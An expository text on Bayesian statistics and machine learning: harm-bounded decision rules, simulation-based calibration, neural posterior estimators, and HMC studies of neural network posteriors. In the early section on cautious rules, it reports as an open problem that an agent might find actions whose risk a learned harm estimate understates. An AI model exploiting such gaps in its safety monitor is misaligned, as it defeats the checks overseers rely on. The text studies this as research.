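If a failure incurs a loss of 10, the Bayes act is to leave the machine alone, with an expected loss of 0.67. A cautious rule that keeps C and has a harm limit of 0.10 would require an inspection, which raises the expected loss under the engineer's own beliefs by 0.33. Accepting this increase makes sense if the engineer doubts the loss assigned to a failure or must keep harm below a fixed rate.

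The guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that the hypotheses form a finite or countable list that includes the true one with positive prior probability, that every hypothesis gives a probability of harm, and that the posterior is exact. Searching the list for the worst case gives no protection if the list omits the real cause of harm. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) attributes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to this kind of omission, because the analysts' models did not take enough account of how the O-ring seals would behave at launch-day temperatures outside the tested range. Likewise, if the engineer's model ignores load, no parameter setting can raise its estimate for the heavily loaded machines alone.

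Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determined which features added to the reward. The agent started with equal belief in all 1,024 possible patterns and computed its posterior exactly. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of several ways of screening actions.

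- Screening by the averaged probability of harm led to no deaths when the limit was strict and frequent deaths when it was loose.
- With α close to 0, the cautious rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little.
- With α close to 1, the rule rejected few actions, and deaths were frequent.
- With α in between, the rule did about as well as the averaged probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
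- The simpler rule was about as conservative as the cautious rule with a low α, although its assumption of independent data did not hold here.

A screen that knew the true pattern also allowed many deaths when it limited the risk of each action to 0.10, because risk accumulates over a long sequence of actions. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying.

The cautious rule showed no clear advantage over ordinary averaging in the experiment, even though the list of hypotheses was complete and the posterior exact. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, where the rule blocked nearly everything. With a large α, the bound was still above the true probability of harm more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. It was usually too low for actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5.

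In a neural network, the rule would also have to work with an approximate posterior. The rule depends on hypotheses with little posterior weight, which a small set of draws, a Gaussian around one peak or a small ensemble is most likely to miss. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. They list as open problems how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of harm and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the estimate understates.

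## Checks on simulated data, where the right answer is known

The decision rules in the previous section all assume an exact posterior. Researchers can use simulated data to test whether a method produces one, because they know the true parameters and can count how often the method's credible intervals contain them.

One simulated dataset is not enough to judge a method, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time and an interval that is far too wide almost never misses. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) therefore averages results over many true values drawn from the prior. The procedure works for any method that produces draws, whether from a Markov chain or a fitted Gaussian.

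### Ranking the true parameter among the draws

Simulation-based calibration has six steps:

1. Draw a parameter setting from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that setting.
3. Run the inference method on the dataset and collect L independent draws.
4. Count how many draws lie below the true value. This count, between 0 and L, is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.
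6. Test whether the histogram is flat, apart from random variation.

The histogram should be flat because the parameter value that produced the simulated data is a random draw from the exact posterior given those data. If the method is correct, the true value and the L draws are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any position among them. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, describes the same idea as a guessing game in which the true value is mixed in with the draws and no strategy can pick it out more often than chance.

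Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 simulations with 99 draws each. There are 100 possible ranks, and grouping them in fives gives 20 bins with an expected count of 50 each. The count in a bin has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9, so counts between about 33 and 68 are unremarkable. With a correct method, each bin has roughly a 1% chance of falling outside that range, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 18%.

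The shape of a histogram that is not flat indicates what is wrong. The table gives the expected counts for a Gaussian posterior.

| Fault in the draws | Shape | Lowest bin | Middle bins (each) | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Spread half as wide as it should be | U | 205 | 25 | 205 |
| Spread 25% too wide | Hump | 20 | 62 | 20 |
| Centre too low by half a standard deviation | Upward slope | 16 | 44 | 126 |

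When the draws are too narrow, the true value often lies beyond nearly all of them, so the outer bins overfill. When they are too wide, the true value falls in the middle bins too often. Draws that are too low leave the true value near the top, so the histogram rises to the right, and draws that are too high make it fall. The mean-field Gaussian fitted to two parameters with a correlation of 0.9 had a standard deviation less than half the correct one, and it would put about 237 true values in each outer bin.

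Smaller errors are harder to find. A spread that is 10% too narrow puts 69 ranks in each outer bin, just outside the expected range, and one that is 5% too narrow puts 59 there, which is within the range expected by chance. With the 5% error, the excess in one outer bin would reach three standard deviations after about 5,000 simulations. A plot of the cumulative distribution of the ranks is more sensitive than a histogram to small deviations at the ends.

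Correlated draws cause false alarms. Neighbouring draws from a Markov chain cluster together, so the true value tends to lie above or below the whole cluster, and the outer bins fill up even if the chain samples from the right distribution. Talts and colleagues recommend thinning the chain according to its effective sample size, which means keeping every 19th draw in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. A deviation that remains after thinning is strong evidence that the chain does not explore the posterior properly.

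### Faults found, and the cost of finding them

Talts and colleagues tried the check on several realistic faults. In one, the simulation used a much wider prior than the fitted model, an easy coding mistake, and the histogram of ranks was U-shaped. In another, HMC gave biased draws for a model of eight schools because the posterior narrows into a funnel that the chain explores badly. Rewriting the model in different coordinates made the histogram flat. An automatic form of variational inference badly underestimated the slope in a simple linear regression.

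The error was hardest to see in a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya, which used a Laplace-based approximation. The histogram from 1,000 simulations looked acceptable, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. Small samples with few positive tests carry little information, so a Gaussian fits badly, as it did for the component that failed once in 20 trials. Talts and colleagues judged the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country where it was 0.1%.

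The check requires one full fit for every simulated dataset. If a fit takes ten minutes, 1,000 of them take about a week on one processor, or under two hours on 100 processors, since the fits are independent. Taking fewer draws from each fit saves little time with MCMC, because warm-up takes just as long and the user still needs about 100 effective draws to judge convergence. For a large neural network, where a single sampling run already takes a lot of computation, 1,000 runs are infeasible.

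Amortised inference removes most of the computation these checks need, because each further dataset takes only a run of the trained network. *BayesFlow 2* reports that the check usually requires hundreds of refits, but takes almost no extra computation once an amortised network is trained. Thiele notes an exception for sequential methods, which save simulations by concentrating them around one observed dataset. The network is then valid only near that dataset, so the user cannot test it on data from the whole prior.

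### A method that ignores the data

Ranking only the parameters can miss serious errors. In the component example, with a uniform prior on the failure rate and 20 trials, a broken method that ignores the trials and always returns draws from the prior would pass. The true rate also comes from the prior, so its rank among those draws is uniform. The true rate would tend to rank high in datasets with many failures and low in datasets with few, but these errors cancel in the combined histogram.

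Simulation-based calibration can detect a model that returns the prior if the test quantity depends on the data as well as the parameters. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that such a model is sure to pass only when the test quantities depend on the parameters alone. A user can rank any number computed from the parameters and the data together, and the most useful is the likelihood of the simulated dataset. Many researchers had concluded that the method could never catch this fault, and *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* still states in July 2026 that a model returning the prior would pass any joint calibration test.

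In the component example, when a simulated dataset has no failures, the likelihood falls steadily as the failure rate rises, and the true rate in such datasets averages 1/22 = 0.045. The true rate therefore has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 95% of the time. With ten failures in 20 trials, this happens 83% of the time. Both percentages would be 50% if the draws came from the exact posterior. With the likelihood, the deviation has the same sign in every dataset, so the deviations don't cancel across datasets. In a test with two Gaussian parameters, Modrák and colleagues found that checking the likelihood revealed the fault after a handful of simulations.

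They also tried less extreme faults on the same problem:

- When the method ignored one of three observations, the likelihood revealed it after about 20 simulations.
- When it ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation on its own revealed the fault much sooner.
- When each parameter had the right distribution but the method treated them as independent, although their correlation was 0.8, the individual parameters passed. The likelihood failed quickly, and so did the sum and the difference of the parameters.

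In the last case, the sum of the two parameters has a variance of 3.6, but the method estimates it as 2, so about 110 of every 1,000 true values fall in each outer bin. The difference has a variance of 0.4, but the method also estimates it as 2, so the outer bins are almost empty.

Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density the method implements is a test quantity that exposes any error, but computing it requires the correct posterior. They recommend testing the individual parameters, the likelihood and a few quantities that matter to the user. Testing many quantities produces more false alarms.

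The likelihood is not always the best quantity to check. In an example from a user forum for Stan, a statistical programming language, one of three proposed ways to code a constrained set of proportions had an exponent that was off by one. The estimates were only slightly biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the error. Checking the prior density or one of the parameters revealed it fastest. Checking the likelihood was slow to reveal it because the mistake affected the prior.

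An engineer would also check the quantity on which the decision depends, such as the failure probability of a particular machine. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks* (Sennhenn-Reulen, 2025) extends the check to such quantities, because people can miscalculate them even after a correct fit. One of its examples is the expected growth of trees of a given diameter across many forest stands, in a model that works on a logarithmic scale. The correct average requires adding half the variance between stands in the exponent. If the standard deviation between stands is 0.5 on that scale, calculating growth for the average stand instead gives a result 12% too low, however good the posterior draws are.

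### Coverage of regions and random reference points

Researchers can test the same property with intervals by measuring expected coverage. They build a 95% region for each simulated dataset and count how many regions contain the true parameters. With 1,000 datasets, the standard error at 95% is 0.7 percentage points, so a result of 92% is clear evidence of overconfidence. For a single parameter, the ranks already test every interval that runs from the lowest value up to a given quantile. Regions are more useful for checking several parameters together, because ranks are computed for one parameter at a time.

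Coverage checks usually use the region of highest posterior density. The researcher computes the density of the approximate posterior at the true parameters, then finds the share of posterior draws with a higher density. Over many simulations, this share should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This requires evaluating the density of the approximate posterior, which many samplers and generative networks cannot do easily.

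*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) proposes a test, known as TARP, that needs only draws:

1. Pick a random reference point in the parameter space.
2. Measure the distance from that point to the true parameters.
3. Find the share of the draws that lie closer to the reference point than the true parameters do.
4. Repeat for many simulated datasets, and check that the shares are uniform.

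The distances depend on the units of the parameters, so Thiele advises putting the parameters on a common scale first. If the reference point is unrelated to the data, a method that returns the prior passes again. The test allows the reference point to depend on the data, which makes the distance a data-dependent quantity of the kind Modrák and colleagues recommend. For the component with ten failures in 20 trials, a reference point at the observed rate of 0.5 is closer to the true rate than to 83% of the draws from the prior.

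### What a pass establishes

All these checks use data simulated from the assumed model. Passing them shows that the computation is right for that model, on average over the prior, but gives no evidence about whether the model is right. The modeller who believed that failure rates never exceed 0.2 could pass every test in this section and still be badly wrong about a component that fails 15 times in 20. The engineer whose fleet model ignores load could also pass them all and be badly wrong. Talts and colleagues therefore treat checks against real data as separate and equally necessary.

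Averaging over the prior can also hide an error that affects the real dataset. With a uniform prior on the component's failure rate, only about 48 of 1,000 simulations have exactly one failure, as the real data do. Suppose a method gives draws with half the correct spread for those datasets and is exact for all others. The expected count in each outer bin is then 57 instead of 50, too small a difference to notice.

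Modrák and colleagues show that the ranks of a correct method are uniform within any subset of datasets, not just overall, so a user can discard simulated datasets that do not resemble the real one before fitting. For example, obtaining 1,000 datasets with exactly one failure takes about 21,000 simulations but only 1,000 fits. This is practical when simulating takes little compute and the user can define what counts as similar, which is harder for high-dimensional data.

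### Overconfidence in neural estimators

Researchers have applied these checks most widely to networks that learn posteriors from simulations. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested the main neural methods and an older family of methods that keep only simulations resembling the data. Every algorithm could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging several networks made the results more reliable.

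Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, argues that overconfidence does more harm in science than underconfidence. A region that is too narrow can lead a scientist to reject a correct value, whereas one that is too wide only fails to reject a wrong one. He proposes a training penalty, called balancing, that favours calibrated or underconfident results. He also treats the inference network as a Bayesian neural network, with a prior designed for this purpose, which reduces overconfidence even with few simulations. Preferring underconfidence does not suit every decision, since an engineer who overstates the chance of failure pays for inspections that are not worth their price.

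Newer methods do better, though not on every problem. Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *OneFlowSBI*, trained one network for many kinds of inference about a simulator and measured its coverage on ten standard tasks, using 1,000 test cases for each. Coverage was close to nominal on eight. The posterior was slightly overconfident on a task with raw binary observations and clearly overconfident on one where much of the data is uninformative.

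The same experiments show that calibration and accuracy are different properties. Nautival and colleagues measured accuracy by training a classifier to distinguish the network's draws from reference posterior draws. On the task with raw binary data, their method was the most accurate or tied for the most accurate, but it was slightly overconfident. On two other tasks, it was much less accurate than the best method, but its coverage was close to nominal. A posterior can be too vague or have the wrong shape for individual datasets and still cover the truth at the right rate overall.

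Calibration checks can give conflicting results. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) tested estimators on datasets five times larger than any they were trained on. The two estimators with the best rank scores had joint coverage below the nominal level, while another had coverage closer to nominal but a worse rank score. The paper concludes that no single diagnostic establishes calibration.

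A researcher who finds miscalibration can sometimes use the same simulations to correct it. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) adjusts the intervals of an approximate posterior so that they are roughly calibrated. Since the correction relies on simulations from the assumed model, it cannot fix errors in that model.

### Prior-data fitted networks against long sampling runs

Prior-data fitted networks go straight from a table of examples to a prediction, so researchers have no parameter draws to rank and must compare the predictions with the posterior predictive distribution instead. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues made this comparison in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (October 2026). The priors behind current networks are too complicated for MCMC, so the researchers built a simpler one. Each simulated table had four input columns, and a small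 neural network with random weights determined the probability of a yes-or-no label.

Researchers trained prior-data fitted networks from scratch on simulated tables and compared their predictions with a large MCMC reference. For each test table, they ran 24 chains from separately trained starting points, with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps per chain. Pooling more than about 12 chains did not improve the reference further. The networks' average log loss was very close to that of the reference for tables of 4 to 4,096 rows.

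The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the remaining error with 64 rows of data, and for over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. These inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes, where a small change in probability can alter a decision. The chains also disagreed most there, so some of the apparent error at any one input may come from the reference.

At 4,096 rows, the network's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the inputs. A 25th chain would do so about 8% of the time (2 in 25). For a network trained mostly on smaller tables, the share was two thirds. These errors did not show up in the calibration slope, which is 1 for a predictor that is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average. The slope was within 0.03 of 1 for every table size from 64 rows up. The approximation also got worse on unfamiliar inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues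 multiplied the input values by 1.5, 2 or 3, which still let them compute the correct posterior, and the gap to the reference grew with the factor.

No such reference exists for the priors that full-scale networks use, but part of the error can still be measured. If several networks train independently on different simulated tables, their average error is exactly the error of their averaged prediction plus a part that averaging removes, which can be measured from how much the networks disagree. For example, if the correct probability is 0.8 and two networks give 0.9 and 0.7, their average is correct, so averaging removes all of their error. If both give 0.8 when the correct probability is 0.6, averaging removes none of the error, and comparing the networks doesn't detect it.

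More training data did not eliminate the disagreement. Beyond about 10,000 simulated training tables, the share of real-data predictions on which two networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design, and larger networks reduced it slowly. Hülskamp and colleagues then compared three ways of averaging over the weights, on 30 real classification datasets:

- A plain deep ensemble of eight networks, or four for the largest size, improved the log predictive density by 1.7–3.1% over its average member.
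- Starting a sampling chain from each member, which makes a Bayesian deep ensemble, added at most 0.42% to that.
- A variational method improved on its own central network by 0.2–2.5% with 1,000 rows of data, and by nothing with 10,000.

The plain ensemble therefore gave most of the possible gain, without any sampler to tune. The result is somewhat more convincing because two of the co-authors, Sommer and Rügamer, argue for sampling in *Position*. It does not show how well sampling works for ordinary networks. A prior-data fitted network can train on unlimited simulated tables, so the exact posterior over its weights would shrink until almost no uncertainty remained. Hülskamp and colleagues had to widen the posterior by hand and tune its width. Also, chains that start at one trained network mostly explore the region around it.

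The gain persisted at full scale, with eight networks of 27.5 million parameters, each trained for about 27.5% of the steps used for the official version of the same design. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets of a public benchmark. Its classification rating, based on comparisons with other methods, was 1,552 against 1,575 for the official network, a difference within the margin of error. Training the members in parallel took about 0.37 times as long as training the official network.

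## Neural network experiments that use long sampling runs as the reference

The exact posterior of a large network trained on real data is unknown, and simulation-based calibration would take too much computation because it needs hundreds of repeated fits. Researchers instead run a careful sampler for as long as their computing resources allow and treat its draws as the reference. Two such studies, from 2020 and 2021, reached opposite conclusions about whether the standard posterior of a neural network predicts well.

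### Better predictions from a cooled posterior

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and of a second network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Their sampler was a variant of SGLD with momentum. It repeatedly lowered its step size towards zero and kept a draw only at the end of each cycle, when the bias was smallest.

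They sampled from a family of distributions with a temperature T:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the posterior. Below 1 it is a cold posterior, which shifts weight towards the most probable settings. In the inspection example, T = 0.5 squares the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The failure probability falls from 0.067 to 0.034, so the engineer no longer inspects. At T = 0.1, setting A has over 99% of the weight, and the engineer is in effect using a single setting again.

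The standard posterior predicted worse than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log predictive density improved clearly once the temperature T was below 0.1. The gain persisted down to T = 0.0001, where the averaged predictions beat those of a single trained network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Bayes' rule gives no reason to cool the posterior. Cooling to T = 0.1 has the same effect as copying every observation ten times and dividing the variance of the Gaussian prior by ten, so it overstates the evidence. Yet many researchers had done it. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that cooled their samplers, one through a programming mistake and another by accident. Others had cooled variational inference by multiplying the KL penalty by a factor between 0.5 and 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work on Bayesian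 deep learning that performed well at T = 1.

*How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* considers three possible causes of the effect: the sampler, the prior and the likelihood. It tests the sampler by tracking quantities whose correct values are known from the physics of the simulated particle, and by comparing the sampler with HMC on small networks and simulated data. Both samplers predicted best at T = 1 there, so the missing accept step did not produce the effect. According to reading notes published under the same title, the networks had at most three hidden layers of ten units and there were 100 simulated observations, so the result may not carry over to realistic networks. Cooling brought no gain when the data came from the assumed model, which is a reason to suspect the prior or the likelihood on real data.

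### Full-data HMC on 512 chips

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the full data instead of minibatches, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. They intended this as a research tool, not a practical method. They also changed the image network so that its posterior was well defined and smooth. The original network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals from each image using the other images in the batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. They replaced it with a normalisation that treats each image separately, and replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images, a number that divides evenly among the chips.

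They aimed for paths a quarter of a cycle long, which is ideal for a Gaussian, and assumed that the posterior is about as wide as the prior in most directions. With a prior variance of 1/5, a quarter cycle has length (π/2) × √(1/5) = 0.702, which takes 70,248 leapfrog steps per draw at a step size of 0.00001. The assumption held reasonably well, since most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's.

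Three chains each produced 290 draws. The first 50 from each chain were discarded, which left 720. Each draw required a path of 70,248 steps, which took about an hour. The 870 paths came to 61 million epochs (passes over the training data), compared with 500 for ordinary training of the same network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and the film reviews, HMC at T = 1 had better accuracy and log predictive density than the 50-member ensemble, a single trained network, SGLD and mean-field variational inference. Calibration was similar for all methods except the single network, which was the worst. HMC also matched or beat the other methods on five small regression datasets, apart from a slightly larger average error on one.

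The gain came from averaging many draws, which gave accurate and well-calibrated predictions. Individual draws were often overconfident, and for some test images the chain moved between draws that gave the correct class a probability near 1 and draws that gave it one near 0. The choice of prior mattered little. On the film reviews, three priors gave accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%.

### Which cheaper methods came closest to HMC

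The 720 draws also served as a reference for judging methods that are practical to run. Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of how close a method's predictions were to the reference. Agreement is the share of test images for which both give the same most probable class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. For a single yes-or-no outcome, it is the gap between the two probabilities of yes.

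In the table, SGHMC is SGLD with momentum, and its cyclical version raises and lowers the step size as the 2020 sampler does. The corrupted images are the CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five intensities. The HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement with HMC, clean | Total variation from HMC, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
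|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC, rescaled steps | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
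| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Cyclical SGHMC came closest to HMC and equalled its accuracy on clean images. Mean-field variational inference was the furthest from HMC of all the methods that average over weights, even though it has a standard Bayesian derivation, unlike an ordinary deep ensemble. The deep ensemble did about as well as SGLD. The paper's text reports a smaller total variation for the ensemble than for SGLD and SGHMC on clean images, but its table shows a slightly larger one. The ensemble did better than SGLD and SGHMC only in agreement with HMC on corrupted images.

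Disagreement between the HMC chains also limits what this comparison can show. One chain predicted a different class from the other two on 6% of clean images, so an agreement of 92.7% is close to the highest score any method could get. The average gap of 0.074 in the HMC row is also large for some decisions. In the inspection example, the engineer's threshold is 0.05, and we could not tell from a reference with an error of that size which side of the threshold a machine falls on.

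### The failure on corrupted images

HMC had the lowest accuracy of any method on corrupted images. Its average was only 0.1 percentage points below a single trained network's, less than the variation between runs, but the single network was better at high corruption intensities. The deep ensemble was six points ahead. Closeness to HMC did not help here either. The two cyclical samplers agreed with HMC more often on these images than plain SGLD and SGHMC did, but were less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the good results of approximate Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign of poor approximation.

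HMC did not show this weakness when the task was to recognise unfamiliar kinds of images. Izmailov and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 network photographs of house numbers along with CIFAR-10 images, and ranked them all by the network's confidence. A CIFAR-10 image ranked above a house number in 88% of pairs with HMC and in 85% with the ensemble. A method designed for this task reached 99%.

They looked for the cause in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers and adding random noise to the test images. On clean digits, HMC and ordinary training did about equally well. At a noise level where the trained network was still right about 60% of the time, a single HMC draw was right only about 20% of the time. They argue that HMC draws fit the training data less well than a trained network does, and that averaging the draws makes up for this on clean images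 but not on noisy ones. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 removed the difference, but changing the width of the prior did not.

A linear model shows one way this can happen. Suppose 100 pixels at the edge of the image are black in every training example. Their weights never affect the likelihood, so their posterior is the prior, with a variance of 1/5. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives the same weights to zero. The two models agree on clean images. If noise then gives each of the 100 pixels a value of 1 or −1, the score shifts by a different random amount in each posterior draw, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2) = 4.5. If the score was 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, about a third of the draws now predict the wrong class, and the averaged confidence drops to about 66%. The noise doesn't affect the model from ordinary training, because its weights on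 those pixels are zero.

Cooling to T = 0.001 reduces the standard deviation of that random amount to 0.14, which fits the experiment on digits. A narrower prior would also shrink the useless weights, but it would restrain the useful ones too, which may be why it did not help. If this explanation is right, an exact posterior can fail on corrupted images because its prior is unsuitable where the data provide no information, and better sampling would not fix that.

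### Where the cold posterior effect came from

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log predictive density. To find out why the 2020 results differed, they reran the earlier team's code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. Augmentation replaces each training image with randomly altered copies, such as mirrored or shifted ones.

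| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Log loss at T = 1 | Log loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalisation the network used. This is plausible because augmentation can make the likelihood undercount the data. Suppose a network trains on 50,000 photographs and their mirror images, and the mirror images are as informative as the photographs. The network has learned from 100,000 images but the likelihood counts only 50,000, so the posterior variance is about twice what it should be, and T = 0.5 corrects it. In practice, a mirror image adds less information than a new photograph, so the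 right factor is unknown. One of the four earlier papers that cooled their samplers counted each data point five times for roughly this reason.

The evidence on augmentation is mixed. Wenzel and colleagues also tested a network without augmentation or batch normalisation. Izmailov and colleagues read that result as near-optimal performance at T = 1, while the reading notes describe it as showing the same cold posterior effect. The rerun supports Izmailov and colleagues. The effect on film reviews is harder to explain, because the 2020 experiment on them used no augmentation. Using the earlier code with its default settings, Izmailov and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported, so at least part of that effect may have come from the sampler's settings.

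A minibatch sampler can produce such an effect by itself. In the earlier SGLD example, using a tenth of the data per step raised the variance of the draws from 1.11 to 2.22. Scaling down the injected noise would lower the variance, but only removing that noise entirely would return it to 1.11, because minibatch noise alone produces that much variance. Cooling would then appear to improve on Bayes' rule when it was only correcting the sampler's error.

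The choice of likelihood may also contribute to the cold posterior effect. Curators of image datasets often drop pictures that are hard to label. Suppose four people label each picture and the curators keep only those on which all four agree. If the network gives a label a probability of 0.9, the chance that all four choose it is 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Each label that survives is therefore evidence from four people, and a likelihood that counts it once is too weak. Raising the likelihood to the fourth power, as T = 0.25 does, is then the correct Bayesian calculation. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and do not regard it as evidence against the posterior as a target.

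The 2020 experiment could not separate the effects of the likelihood and the prior, because the temperature acted on both. The reading notes propose giving each its own temperature and argue that the prior matters more. Raising the likelihood of a yes-or-no label to a high power mainly shifts its curve, with little change in shape, so the network has to be more confident to reach the same value. At T = 0.01, the network must give the observed label a probability of 99.3% to reach the value that 50% gave at T = 1. Cooling to T = 0.01 also divides the prior variance by 100.

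Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the effect in seven approximate methods that are practical to run, using three image datasets, four priors and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. They left out data augmentation so that it would not confound the results. The effect was strong for mean-field variational inference, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weaker for methods that train several networks at once and push them apart. Swapping one simple prior for another made little difference.

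Augmentation therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study in which the effect persisted after augmentation was properly built into the Bayesian model. For mean-field methods, they cite Odgers and colleagues' finding that the approximation is too wide on familiar inputs, which cooling corrects. The experiment included no long sampling run, so its results describe the approximations and not the posterior. Cheng and colleagues also kept the prior widths fixed and chose the training settings by accuracy, which may have disadvantaged methods with better probabilities. They advise choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on held-out data, and only then considering the prior.

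An improvement from cooling shows that something in the calculation is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause, which may be miscounted data, an unsuitable likelihood, a biased sampler or an approximation of the wrong shape.

### The dispute over convergence

All the comparisons with HMC assume that its chains had reached the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, and they concede that most of the posterior could lie in a region that no chain has found. Their evidence is indirect:

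- R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews.
- Performance on the test images stopped improving after about 50 iterations.
- With the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.
- On a small synthetic regression problem, two chains gave almost identical predictions.

Against this, some individual weights had very large R-hat values, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

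Statisticians criticised the 1.1 threshold. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the Stan users' forum, one contributor called it much laxer than the 1.01 that specialists now recommend. Under the formula Izmailov and colleagues used, two long chains reach 1.1 when their averages lie about 0.37 standard deviations apart. Under the 1.01 standard, whose formula also takes a square root, the limit is about 0.20. If the predicted probability for an image has a standard deviation of 0.3 across draws, two chains could differ by 11 percentage points in their average probability and still pass at 1.1. The same contributor noted that even good chains should produce a few high values among more than 100,000 quantities, but thought the overall pattern still suggested that the chains had not converged.

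A more fundamental objection is that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so agreement on predictions does not show that the chains have sampled it properly. Many weight settings produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones. Regions that hold simple functions should therefore dominate the average. If the chains moved between regions but spent too much time in the small ones, they could agree with each other and still overrepresent complicated functions that generalise poorly. On this view, HMC generalises worse than ordinary training because the chains sampled the posterior badly.

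The premise of that last step holds for only some of the results. HMC generalised worse than ordinary training on heavily corrupted images, but on clean test images it was six percentage points more accurate than a single trained network, the opposite of what we would expect if it oversampled poor regions. The step also assumes that exact Bayesian averaging cannot do worse than ordinary training, which is true on average when the true parameters are drawn from the prior. But a Gaussian prior on every weight is chosen for convenience, and it has the most influence on inputs unlike the training data, as with the black pixels. Exact sampling could therefore do worse than ordinary training on corrupted images.

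The proposed mechanism can cause lasting bias only if chains rarely move between regions. HMC with its accept step leaves the posterior unchanged, so a chain that moves freely between regions spends the right share of its time in each in the long run. If such moves are rare, chains that started in different places would usually give different predictions. But they could all have missed the same region, and R-hat would not reveal this.

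Defenders of the experiment reply that convergence matters for the predictions, because users act on those, and not for the weights. Two chains can have different weights simply because their units are in a different order. In the Stan discussion, Matt Hoffman, a co-author of the 2021 paper, added that the weights can also make convergence look better than it is. A sampler that constantly exchanged random pairs of units, which is a legitimate MCMC move, would have excellent R-hat values for its weights without ever finding a new function.

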